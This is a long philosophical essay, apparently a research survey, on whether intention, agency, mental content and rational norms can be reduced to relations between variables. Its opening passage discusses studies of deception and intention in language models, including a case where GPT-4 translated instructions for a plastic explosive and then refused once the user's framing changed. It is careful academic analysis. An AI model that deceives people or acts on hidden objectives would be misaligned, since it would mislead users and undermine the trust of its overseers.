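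These tests are weaker than the one on CoinRun, because the guarantee reaches the model as a sentence in its input. The heated room's controller also changes its output when its reading changes, but its rule stays the same. Ward and colleagues treated any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy, while admitting that it is unclear how far the notion of a policy applies to language models. In one of their tests, GPT-4 translated instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, GPT-4 learned from the extra sentence what the text was about, or gave more weight to avoiding harm because of it. Smith and colleagues raise the same problem for experiments on deception in general. A new prompt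 may change what a model believes, or it may only lead the model to play a different role, and it is difficult to tell which.

Even a clean result would not show where the objective came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system, and argues that no existing experiment on deception has established this for a language model. An objective that came from the training or the prompt would explain the same behaviour. But people also take on goals from parents and employers and pursue them intentionally. Ward and colleagues' definition concerns what a system is aiming at, whatever the source of that aim. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) focuses instead on the designers, and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure.

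In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) consider programs that have no model of the world and look up each action in a learned rule. They cite the legal philosopher Antony Duff's view that a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might produce it, and act because of that belief. None of this requires planning, and people do many things intentionally out of habit. The argument is plausible for the intention with which someone acts, provided that a learned rule can count as containing a belief. It does not extend to intentions about future actions, such as what to do next week.

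### When the right states cause the wrong thing

Davidson himself found the best-known difficulty with explaining an action by the desire and belief that cause it. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally.

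In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise starts a stampede of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. In an example of Chisholm's, a nephew on his way to murder his uncle is so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The gunman and the nephew do act, though the result they wanted comes about by accident, whereas the climber does not act at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution to these cases.

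Ward and colleagues handle the nephew's case by using his beliefs. In his causal model the pedestrian and his uncle are two people, so he sees no benefit in hitting the pedestrian. The gunman's case shows the limits of this approach. Suppose he thinks that his bullet will hit with probability 0.5, and that there is also a probability of 0.001 that it will miss and start a fatal stampede. If the death is worth 1 to him and firing costs nothing, firing is worth 0.501. If the death were guaranteed only in the cases where the bullet would hit, holding fire would be worth 0.5, slightly less than firing. The stampede cases have to be included too, so the definition implies that he intentionally causes the death by stampede. If he had never thought of the pigs, the definition would give the usual verdict, that he does not. If firing had a small cost, the direct hits alone could be enough, and the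 definition would again give the usual verdict. The verdict should not depend on whether he thought of the pigs or on a small cost of firing.

A common proposal is that the result must come about in roughly the way the agent planned. This condition can be stated in terms of relations between variables. If the path from the bullet to the victim is blocked in the gunman's causal model, he no longer has a reason to fire, unless firing has almost no downside for him. He would still fire if only the path through the pigs were blocked. He was therefore relying on the bullet's path, and the death is intentional only if it came about by that path. It is hard to decide how much detail the description of the path should include. A killer who aims at the heart and hits the head has departed from his plan, but nobody would call the death an accident.

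The climber's case needs a different condition, because Ward and colleagues' definition starts from a decision and he never made one. If a modeller treats the loosening of his hands as a decision, it meets every condition in that definition, since it gets him what he wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that by then he had no alternative, and their definition requires at least two possible actions. That gives the right answer, but only because the modeller has already judged that the climber could not control the movement.

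*Cost and Actual Causation* (2017) suggests that an intentional action consists of an intention and a movement, where the intention is a direct cause of the movement in the model. Someone might intend to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and the intention might make them so nervous that they shake. If the model includes the nervousness as a separate variable, the intention is no longer a direct cause, so the shaking correctly doesn't count as intentional. But a modeller could also add the nerve signals between intention and movement in an ordinary wave of the hand, and then the wave wouldn't count as intentional either.

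Other philosophers look at how the cause operates. A climber who lets go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed that a latch fastened the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would loosen in the same way in each case. This comparison is close to applying Kenton and colleagues' test for agents within a single movement, by changing how the grip affects the weight on the rope, making the change noticeable, and seeing whether the movement adjusts. Harry Frankfurt similarly held that a movement is an action only if the agent guides it while it is happening, and that what came before the movement cannot settle whether it is an action.

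Both ideas describe relations among variables, and both exclude the climber. Very quick actions, such as flicking a switch, leave no time for correction, so the adjustment has to show up between one occasion and the next. Cases where someone else makes the adjustments are harder. Suppose a scientist reads the climber's wishes from his brain and moves the climber's hands by remote control, adjusting for sticky ropes and latches. The movements are sensitive enough, but they seem to be the scientist's. One could also require the correction to take place within the agent. A causal model can express this once we settle which variables belong to the agent, so the reduction again depends on solving the problem of boundaries.

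### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe approached intentional action from the agent's side. Suppose a man is pumping poisoned water into a house. If someone asks why he is poisoning the household and he sincerely answers that he wasn't aware of doing so, he is not doing it intentionally. Anscombe concluded that when people do something intentionally, they know without observation that they are doing it. A spectator has to look at a board to find out what someone is writing on it, but the writer doesn't. If the writing doesn't match what the writer thinks they are writing, then, in Anscombe's phrase, "the mistake is in the performance", whereas if it doesn't match an observer's record, the mistake is in the record. This suggests that a description in terms of variables, which is an observer's description, leaves out something that the agent has.

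The evidence that agents always have such knowledge is mixed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "I didn't realise I was doing that" usually expresses complete unawareness, so Anscombe's example may show only that an agent can't be completely unaware of an intentional action. Davidson described a man who presses hard on a sheet of paper, hoping to make ten carbon copies. If the tenth copy comes out, he made it intentionally, but he did not know at the time that he was making it.

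People are also unreliable about their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants explained their behaviour by reasons that could not have been the real ones. They concluded that people work out their own mental states by interpretation. They accepted that these interpretations are often right, and their review is more about why people act than what they are doing.

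When agents do know their actions without looking, an ordinary mechanism could explain how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of movement in which the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and uses the copy to predict the movement. It then compares the prediction with the intended movement and with sensory feedback, and the person feels in control when they match. In a stochastic process, an internal variable would carry information about the next action before any sensor registers it, because the same command produces both the variable's value and the action. The heated room's controller could record its last command and so track the heater's state correctly without a sensor on the heater.

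That accounts for knowledge without observation, but not for where the mistake lies. If the heater breaks, the recorded command is "on" but the heater is off. From the probabilities, we can tell only that the two differ. An engineer will repair the heater and leave the record alone, because the heater is supposed to follow the command.

### The disappearing agent

Some philosophers think that no causal chain between mental states, even one that isn't deviant, amounts to a person acting. David Velleman argued in 1992 that a person can always disown the desire that moves them, as an addict may. The desire then causes the movement, but the person does not take part in it. Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons can play the agent's part, because no agent can disown it. Bratman instead gives this role to policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons, because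 such policies unify a person's life over time. Both solutions keep the causal theory and add states to the chain.

Jennifer Hornsby thinks a causal theory can't account for the agent by adding more states, because each state is just another item in the causal chain and a person is not. Alfred Mele, who defends the causal theory, agrees that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires don't. But he thinks the theory can still succeed, because the agent is the human being who has these states, and the theory was meant to explain what it is for that human being to act intentionally. An addict who acts on a craving they hate still takes part in the action, but in a defective way.

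Mele's reply fits well with a description in terms of variables. A glider is not one of the cells that make it up, yet an observer who has listed those cells and their relations has not left the glider out. Hornsby could answer that a glider's motion is not an action, so the comparison presupposes what has to be shown. On the main alternative view, the agent, as a lasting thing, causes the action directly and not through its states. But C. D. Broad objected in 1952 that something present all along cannot explain why an action happens at one moment rather than another. If the theorist answers that the agent changed just beforehand, that change is a state of the agent and can enter the model as a variable.

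Other philosophers hold that agency is visible only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do, and that no theory of causes can capture it. That position is consistent, but it does not explain how people control their movements when those movements have causes.

### Commitment over time

Ward and colleagues say that their definition captures commitment because an agent that chooses a whole policy commits itself to later actions. But a policy specifies what someone would do in every future situation, whether they have already decided or will decide when the time comes. On Bratman's account, the point of having intentions is to settle what to do in advance, so that the agent and other people can make further plans around that decision.

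Suppose two travellers each have one holiday to take, and value Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie at 10 each. The first settles on Daytona Beach and the second on Poughkeepsie. Their desires and beliefs did not favour either place, so something else must now distinguish them. A week later, a better weather forecast raises the value of Poughkeepsie to 11 for both. If they simply pursued whatever they now valued most, both would go there. If each reconsiders only when the other place is better by at least 3, the first still goes to Daytona Beach. The two travellers then have the same beliefs and the same desires about the two places, but they act differently because of what they decided earlier. In general, a commitment requires that

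P(destination | present beliefs and desires, earlier decision) ≠ P(destination | present beliefs and desires)

For this to hold without the past acting directly on the future, the process must contain a further internal variable that stores the decision. The variable must resist small changes in the reasons but not large ones. For example, a hurricane that cut the value of Daytona Beach to 2 should reopen the question. The variable can also exist before it has any visible effect. Someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow need not do anything about it until then, so before that the variable may affect only what the person would do under other conditions.

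Persistence is not enough for a variable to count as an intention, since a stiff switch also stays where it is until something pushes it hard enough. A non-refundable hotel deposit would also make the first traveller stick with Daytona Beach, by changing what the options are worth. To count as an intention, the variable should, when set to "Daytona Beach", make the traveller more likely to look for a hotel there, to try the train if the flights are full, and to turn down an invitation elsewhere for the same week. An experimenter who could change the variable from outside, leaving the beliefs and desires alone, should see all of these tendencies change together.

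These conditions are all relations between variables, but nobody has isolated a variable in people that meets them. Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that a separate state is needed. On his view, carrying out a plan is subject to the same rational requirements as any action in progress, and booking the hotel is an early part of going on holiday, much as breaking the eggs is part of making an omelette. The stored decision would then be a record of which action is under way. Bratman's case for a distinct state rests largely on people's limited time to think. A reasoner that could compare the two resorts again every morning without spending time or effort would need such a state less, although anyone travelling with it would still want to know where to book.

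## What beliefs and goals are about

The traveller's stored decision is a state inside a person, but it is about a resort in Florida. A state's content is what it is about, and a reduction needs a relation between variables that gives an internal state one content rather than another. Statistical dependence is the obvious candidate, since beliefs about dogs tend to occur when dogs are around.

### Why correlation is not content

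Suppose a cat has an internal state that sends it up a tree whenever the state is on. Dogs chase the cat and foxes leave it alone, but in poor light a fox can look like a dog. On any given occasion the probabilities are:

| What is nearby | State on | State off |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| A fox | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.60 |

The standard measure of dependence between two variables is their mutual information,

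I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of values. It is zero if the variables are independent. Otherwise it gives the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The cat's state and the presence of a dog share 0.49 bits.

Swapping X and Y doesn't change their mutual information, so the dog carries as much information about the cat's state as the state carries about the dog, yet the dog isn't about the cat's state. Mutual information also comes in degrees, whereas a belief that a dog is near is simply about a dog. And the state shares information with many things at once, including 0.32 bits with the presence of a dog or a fox. If it comes on exactly when there is a dog-like image on the cat's retina, it shares 0.72 bits with that image. A rule that picked the strongest correlation would make the state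 about the image, even though the cat is running away from the dog.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, adds that mutual information is an average. If one message is that your grandmother has had a stroke and another is that your daughter is getting married, we can average the amount of information in the two messages, but not their content.

### Information that cannot be false

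Dretske therefore defines the content of a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some.

A lower threshold would have odd results. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that it is raining and the information that it is windy, each with probability 0.91, but not the information that it is both raining and windy, which has a probability of only 0.83 if the two are independent. Information would also be lost along a chain of copies, even if every copy met the threshold.

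The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be equally warm, because it would give the same reading if the second room were cold. Dretske's probabilities therefore need more than recorded frequencies. They need the kind of base that worlds A and B showed to be necessary for agency. Another worry is that k stands for what the receiver knows, and knowledge is itself about something. Dretske thought he could eliminate k by applying the definition again to that knowledge.

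Information in this sense is never false, but beliefs often are. When the cat's state is on, the probability of a dog is 0.9, so the state does not carry the information that a dog is near. It does carry the information that a dog or a fox is near, which has probability 1. If that is what the state means, a cat that flees from a fox has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, a drug or an electrode that turned on the state would also become part of what the state means. A theory of content has to exclude some causes without first assuming what the state is about.

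Counting only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light, does not settle what the state means. It might mean "dog in good light", or it might mean "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" at dusk. The probabilities do not determine whether its meaning is the same in both conditions.

### Causes that depend on other causes

Fodor's own solution ranks the causes. A state means "dog" if it meets three conditions:

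1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and does not consist in one link having grown out of another.

Foxes trigger the cat's state because they look like dogs. If the cat stopped responding to dogs, it would stop responding to foxes too, but it could learn to tell foxes from dogs and still flee from dogs. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they already salivated at food, even though salivation is not a thought about food.

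An experimenter could look for such dependence by intervening on mechanisms, as Kenton and colleagues do in their test for agency. The result would depend on how the experimenter broke the link between dogs and the state. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer turn on the state, but a fox at dusk would still produce the old image and send the cat up its tree. If the experimenter cut the connection between the image and the state, neither dogs nor foxes would turn it on. The link from the image is therefore more basic than the link from dogs, and by Fodor's conditions the state is about the image. Fodor knew of this difficulty. Real animals recognise dogs by many different images, sounds and smells, but that only means that no single link supports all the others.

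An electrode could turn on the state whether or not dogs did, which violates the second condition. Critics also ask why a fox's ability to affect some neurons should depend on a dog's ability to do so. The natural answer is that the cat mistakes the fox for a dog, but this already assumes that the state means "dog".

### Content from selection and learning

A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure. Whether it is a thermometer or a pressure gauge depends on its function. If biology supplies functions without a designer, it may supply content as well. On the most popular account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because animals still have hearts today as a result of past hearts pumping blood. A damaged heart still has that function. In the same way, a state could have the function of indicating dogs and sometimes fail to do so.

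Dretske later took this view, with learning as one source of functions. In Stich's summary, conditioning leads a state to cause a movement because of what the state indicates, and indicating that thing becomes its function. But if a fox had appeared at dusk during the cat's training, the state would have been activated too, so the training fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog". A teacher's intentions could decide between the two, but that explanation would rely on another mind.

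Evolutionary history can also leave it unclear what a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Dretske's example of marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down into oxygen-free mud. Oxygen would kill them, so a bar magnet held above them leads them up to where they die. If the function of the internal magnets is to indicate oxygen-free mud, they have misrepresented where it is, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Selection favoured both, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

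Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the signal. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this approach to monkeys' alarm calls, where the content of a call is the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. If escaping a dog helps a cat 100 times as much as a needless climb harms it, the cat does better by climbing whenever the chance of a dog is above about 1%. A state that makes cats climb could therefore have spread because it helped them escape dogs, even if it was wrong 19 times out of 20, and on this account it would still mean "dog". Rules based on how often the state and dogs occur together are unlikely to give that answer.

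The frog is the standard test case. It snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. For Millikan, its visual state means that frog food is there, because only food explains how snapping helped its ancestors. Karen Neander argued that the state means that something small, dark and moving is there, because a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value and so couldn't have been selected for responding to it. Both accounts draw a definite answer from the same history, but a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving thing with no food value is mistaken on Millikan's account and not on Neander's.

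Goals need a slightly different treatment because what a goal is about may never happen, and so can't have caused the goal. The natural extension is to say that a desire is about the result that past desires of its kind brought about, if that result explains why creatures still have them. Paul Pietroski invented imaginary creatures called kimu to cast doubt on this. A mutation gives the kimu an internal state that comes on when they see red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators in the valley, which is the only reason the mutation spread. On Millikan's account, the kimu don't want to see red, even though red is the only thing they respond to.

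The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers regarded psychosemantics as a failure because nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. Its author thought the theories had still made important progress. Selection explains how a state can be wrong, which information alone could not do. But there is still no agreed rule for choosing among the several things that a selection history explains equally well.

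### Swampman

A history consists of earlier values of variables, which a stochastic process already includes. The claim that a trait spread because of what it did is causal, but it requires only the interventions that agency already needed. History-based accounts are therefore compatible with reducing content to relations between variables, but not with reducing it to a system's present state and its present rules for responding, which are all that interpretation maps and teleo-environments use. Virgo and colleagues allow a role for the past in a footnote, where they suggest that evolution might have selected for one of a machine's many interpretations.

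In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman recognises nobody, because he has never met anybody, and has no thoughts, although he could acquire some in time. Selection-based accounts also imply that none of his organs has a function.

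Suppose the process is a Markov chain that includes every physical variable. What happens next then depends only on the present state, so Swampman is as likely to do any given thing as Davidson would have been in the same surroundings. Even if Davidson had many beliefs and Swampman has none, this would not change any prediction made from the full state. An observer who doesn't know the full state can still use history as evidence about it. But then content only indicates what a creature will do and doesn't help determine it.

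According to an informal survey in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the Swampman case is the main thing that puts the author's colleagues off history-based accounts. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) accepts that Swampman has no beliefs and gives two reasons. The first is that only history can determine what a thought refers to. Swampman's brain has no purpose, so he uses it neither correctly nor incorrectly, and his states are neither true nor false. The second is that psychologists can generalise from one human to another because humans share an ancestry that keeps them alike. Swampman resembles humans only because he happens to resemble Davidson, so human psychology does not cover him. This second reason seems to prove less than Millikan needs, because human psychology would not cover an intelligent alien either, and nobody would conclude that the alien had no beliefs.

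David Papineau has offered a milder defence, on which beliefs are selected states in the actual world, even if a merely possible Swampman would have beliefs without any selection. As Peter Schulte has objected, this gives up the reduction, because if there could be beliefs without a history of selection, such a history is not what makes something a belief.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, leave history out on purpose. They ask which correlations a system needs now in order to go on existing. Their procedure has four steps:

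1. Divide the world into a system and an environment, and choose a period of time and a probability for each combination of their starting states.
2. Choose a "viability function", which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period. They use negative entropy, because an organism that spreads over many possible states has probably died.
3. Scramble the correlation between system and environment at the start, while keeping the probabilities for each of them separately.
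4. Let both versions run and compare the system's viability at the end.

Moving rocks at random between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year. But birds that have hidden food and remember where will often starve if someone moves them to a random forest. The birds' memories are therefore valuable to them in a way that a rock's correlations with its field are not.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert find out which part of the correlation matters by scrambling only some of it. They group states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish states within a group. They look for the grouping that removes the most mutual information without reducing viability, and call the remaining mutual information semantic information. In their example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows exactly where, so it shares log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with the environment.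 The agent can eat any food within one step, so it gains nothing by distinguishing the three central places. Grouping these leaves 1.37 bits. Scrambling everything would reduce the agent's viability by about 22 bits.

They define the content of an internal state as the probability of each state of the environment, given that internal state, after the harmless scrambling. When an agent is heading for the second place, the content of its internal state is that the food is in the second, third or fourth place, with a probability of one third each.

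The method does surprisingly well with the cat. If a fox affects the cat's survival no more than an empty garden does, one can group "fox" with "neither", which reduces the shared information from 0.53 bits to 0.49. The content of the "on" state becomes a 90% chance of a dog and a 10% chance of no dog, with no separate probability for a fox. The measure also has a direction, since it depends on the cat's survival and not the garden's.

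The account handles error less well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as mistaken when it reduces viability, as it would for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. This definition covers a creature that systematically misuses good information, but not a healthy cat that mistakes a fox for a dog one evening. A 90% chance that the animal is a dog is not false just because it turns out to be a fox.

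The scientist also chooses the viability function, and low entropy is only a rough guide to survival, since a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy. The measure may also still depend on history through the starting probabilities. Swampman's apparent memories of Davidson's house match the real house, but whether they are correlated with it depends on which other cases we group with his. In a collection of random swamp creatures, there would be no correlation to scramble. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second measure, for information that a system acquires over time, and Swampman could score well on it as soon as he saw a tree and walked around it.

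### Twin Earth

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that water is replaced by a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have the same internal states and receive the same stimuli. Putnam argued that the word "water" refers to H₂O when the first woman uses it and to XYZ when her double does, and many philosophers have concluded that their beliefs differ too. The women have the same transducer, and any interpretation map that fits one fits the other. If their beliefs differ, the reduction must therefore include a variable for the liquid each woman calls water.

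Adding those variables helps only partly. There is never any XYZ on Earth, and nothing shares information with a variable that has only one value. The first woman's thought therefore shares information with the presence of H₂O but not with that of XYZ, and the reverse is true of her double's. But on Earth, "H₂O is present" and "a watery liquid is present" are true on the same occasions. If someone secretly filled her glass with XYZ, she would have the same thought as before, which suggests that it was about watery liquid all along and that the two women agree. Anyone who thinks they disagree needs a further fact, such as which liquid she learned the word from. Millikan considers someone who is moved to Twin Earth without noticing. His past connects his thoughts to water and his present responses connect them to XYZ, so the variables have to include his past as well as his surroundings.

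### Seven biscuits

A child counts the biscuits in a jar and believes there are seven. She has not learned to multiply, and does not believe that the square of the number is 49. Suppose that the content of a belief is the set of possible states of the world in which it is true. The jar holds seven biscuits in exactly the states in which the square of the number is 49, so the two beliefs have the same content. An interpretation map that assigns her probabilities for the number of biscuits must therefore give both beliefs the same probability, even though she holds only the first.

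More facts about the jar would not settle whether an internal state is about the number of biscuits or the square of that number. Each possible number has its own square, so any internal state shares as much information with the square as with the number. Experiments can't separate the two either, because changing the number also changes the square. Putting seven biscuits in the jar, for example, always makes the square 49.

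Dretske's definition makes some distinctions of this kind. If all the balls in a room happen to be plastic, a state can carry the information that something is a ball without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the connection is accidental. But the square of seven is necessarily 49, so a signal that makes it certain that there are seven biscuits also makes it certain that the square of their number is 49.

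An observer could add impossible states, such as one in which there are seven biscuits and the square of their number is 48. Interpretation maps allow this because the observer invents the hidden variable. The child could then be sure that there are seven biscuits but undecided about the square. But no jar is ever in such a state, so neither correlation with jars nor a history of dealing with them could give a belief this content.

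The other option is to add variables for the form a belief takes inside the head. Suppose one internal variable registers "there are seven" and another registers "the square of the number is 49". In the child, only the first is on, and it leads her to put out seven plates. The second, if it were on, would lead her to say yes when a teacher asked whether the square was 49. Arithmetic lessons raise the probability that the first will turn on the second. These are ordinary relations between variables, and they separate the two beliefs. Many causal theorists already assume there are inner symbols of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, links between symbols might also explain how anyone can think about addition, which doesn't cause anything.

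But distinguishing beliefs by form alone makes too many distinctions. A bilingual child might store "seven" and "sept" separately, yet her belief that there are seven biscuits is a single belief. A reductionist could count two forms as the same belief if they have the same effects on other states and on actions. But a mathematician and a child can both believe that there are seven biscuits, even though the number seven leads the mathematician to many thoughts that the child never has. So only some differences in effects can count as differences in belief. If the standard is too strict, the child and the mathematician have no beliefs in common, and if it is too loose, believing that there are seven biscuits is once again the same as believing that the square of their number is 49.

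## Whether norms can be found among probabilities

A norm is a standard that something can meet or fall short of. Beliefs, goals and intentions are all subject to norms, so a reduction has to find norms among the probabilities or explain where else they come from. For example, a child who counts seven biscuits in a jar of eight has made a mistake. A stochastic process can include that event, perhaps with a 5% chance that a child of her age will miss a biscuit. But this only makes the miscount unlikely, and unlikely events need not be mistakes. If a cold room stays cold one time in ten when heated, that outcome is unlikely but not a mistake. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) observes that agents can fail at what they do, whereas planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

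Norms are not averages. If most children miscounted a set of eight objects, eight would still be the right answer. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) credit Georges Canguilhem with a similar point about medicine, that distance from the population average is not the right starting point for understanding disease. They also recall David Hume's more general claim that no statement about how things are justifies a conclusion about how they ought to be.

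### Davidson's argument against strict laws

In 1970 Davidson argued in *Mental Events* that norms of rationality prevent any exact law from linking mental events to physical ones. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can attribute beliefs and desires one at a time, because each makes sense only alongside others.
2. The whole set must be largely rational. If a person seemed confused about everything, we would have no reason to credit them with any particular belief.
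3. Interpreters therefore keep revising what they attribute to a person, so that the person still makes sense as new evidence comes in.
4. Physical descriptions answer to different evidence. A physicist explains one physical change by other physical conditions, and never revises a measurement to make an atom more reasonable.
5. An exact law from brain states to beliefs would dictate what a person believes, however unreasonable the result. Anyone who followed the law in such a case would no longer be using the concept of belief.

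Suppose a certain pattern has occurred in Ann's brain whenever she thought it was raining. One morning the pattern occurs, but Ann hangs out the washing, waters the garden and tells a neighbour how dry it is. An interpreter will conclude that she doesn't think it is raining, and that the pattern was never a perfectly reliable sign that she did.

Davidson compares rationality to the rule that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If measurements seemed to break this rule, we would suspect that a rod had bent or that the test was faulty, because without the rule we couldn't assign lengths at all. Physics therefore has built-in standards too, but Davidson argues that they differ from the standards for belief, and that a law combining the two vocabularies would have to meet both.

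Davidson accepts rough generalisations, including probabilistic ones. "People who expect rain usually carry umbrellas" supports good predictions, but he denies that anyone could refine it into an exact law without changing the vocabulary. A strict law may involve chance, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, it has to mention everything that could make a difference, so that any remaining uncertainty is a brute fact about the world. Replacing deterministic laws with a stochastic process therefore doesn't escape the argument.

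Davidson still thought that mental events are physical events. Some mental events cause physical events, and he assumed that every cause and its effect fall under some strict law. If no strict law mentions beliefs or desires, the law that covers a mental event must describe it in physical terms, and an event with a physical description is a physical event. He also accepted that the mental supervenes on the physical, but he denied that bridge laws could reduce one to the other.

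### Definitions that include rationality

The formal definitions of belief and goal require rationality. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, an observer may attribute beliefs to a machine only if those beliefs change by Bayes' rule and the machine acts optimally on them. This rules out attributing a wildly unreasonable set of beliefs, so the definition satisfies the constraint that Davidson thought a bridge law would violate.

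Biehl and Virgo's definition also avoids a sharper version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jaegwon Kim. If someone believes p, and believes that p entails q, they ought to believe q. Kim takes this connection to be necessary, since we would not attribute the first two beliefs to someone who lacked the third. Now suppose that exact laws matched each belief to a brain state. A physical law linking the brain states would then explain why the third belief accompanies the others. But physical laws could have been different, so the rational connection could have been different too. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, the rational connection could not have been different. If rewiring a machine stopped it from satisfying Bayes' rule, an observer could no longer attribute beliefs to it, because the definition requires beliefs to change by that rule.

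Davidson had another reason for thinking that attributions must stay open to revision, which is that we never know that they fit all possible evidence. But a policy specifies a response to every possible history, so a definition can refer to all the evidence even though no observer could collect it. Davidson saw no compelling reason to deny that some physical description might apply to exactly the same events as a mental one, but he thought we could never have good reason to trust the match. This seriously limits what we can discover about Ann, but it leaves open whether the facts about her beliefs are facts about a process.

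People often break Bayes' rule, so a definition of belief that required them to follow it exactly would imply that they have no beliefs. Davidson asked only for a large degree of consistency. He expected several interpretations of a person to be acceptable compromises, perhaps with no objective grounds for choosing among them. A more tolerant definition would have to specify how much irrationality to allow, and of what kinds.

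John McDowell doubts that anyone can write down the standard of rationality. He argues that our grasp of what reason requires can always fall short of what it does require, especially when we weigh evidence or decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Davidson relied on standards that people can state, and that a claim about how people ought to think does not rule out a law that predicts how they will think. This seems right about laws, but a definition of agency by optimality includes the standard itself, so if McDowell is right, Bayes' rule and maximising success are at best parts of that standard.

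Under an exact definition, a system also cannot reason badly. The controller of the heated room can have a false belief about a hot room, because an observer can compare the beliefs attributed to it with the actual room. But a machine that updates its beliefs wrongly fails to qualify for that interpretation, rather than breaking a norm. An account of norms has to allow a system to be subject to a standard and still fall short of it.

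### Dispositions and mistakes

Saul Kripke made this difficulty famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He describes someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 + 57, they say 125. Kripke asks what fact about them makes 125 the answer they ought to give, considering what they meant by "plus" in the past.

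The obvious candidate is that they were already disposed to say 125. Kripke raises three objections:

- A person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, and nobody is disposed to give their sum.
- People are disposed to make mistakes.
- A disposition determines what someone would say, and this doesn't settle what they ought to say.

A policy is a table of dispositions with a probability for each response, so the objections to dispositional accounts apply to it too. Suppose a pupil adding 68 and 57 forgets to carry six times in ten and answers 115. If the pupil's most probable answer determined the rule, the pupil would be correctly following a rule other than addition, and would be making a mistake the four times in ten they answered 125.

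Simon Blackburn replied that people are also disposed to check and withdraw their answers. Suppose that each time the pupil checks a wrong answer, there is a 50% chance of changing it to 125, and that each check of 125 has a 2% chance of changing it to a wrong answer. After many checks, the pupil's answer will be 125 with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or about 96%. A relation among variables then identifies 125 as the answer the pupil would settle on, a standard that the usual first answer fails to meet. Blackburn also pointed out that even a glass's fragility could appear in endlessly many ways, so finiteness is no special problem for arithmetic.

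This does not help with people who would stick to a mistake however often they checked. One can specify ideal conditions in which they would get the sum right, but it would be circular to define these as the conditions in which people add correctly. Kripke would also ask why anyone ought to give the answer they would settle on.

Paul Horwich and others reject that last demand. They hold that what someone means has consequences for what they ought to say, but is not itself a fact about what they ought to do. If "plus" means addition, 125 is the true answer, and anyone who wants to give true answers has a reason to give it. The reductionist still has to explain why the word means addition and not quaddition. This is the same kind of problem as explaining why the cat's state means "dog" and not "dog or fox", and it is just as hard, but it does not require a separate account of "ought".

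### Norms from an observer

The easiest source of a norm for goals is an observer who chooses one, as with the good set in the good regulator theorem. Virgo and colleagues say that this set concerns what should happen, so they do not expect it to be a physical property of the system. It might represent a designer's specification for a robot or a biologist's hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history.

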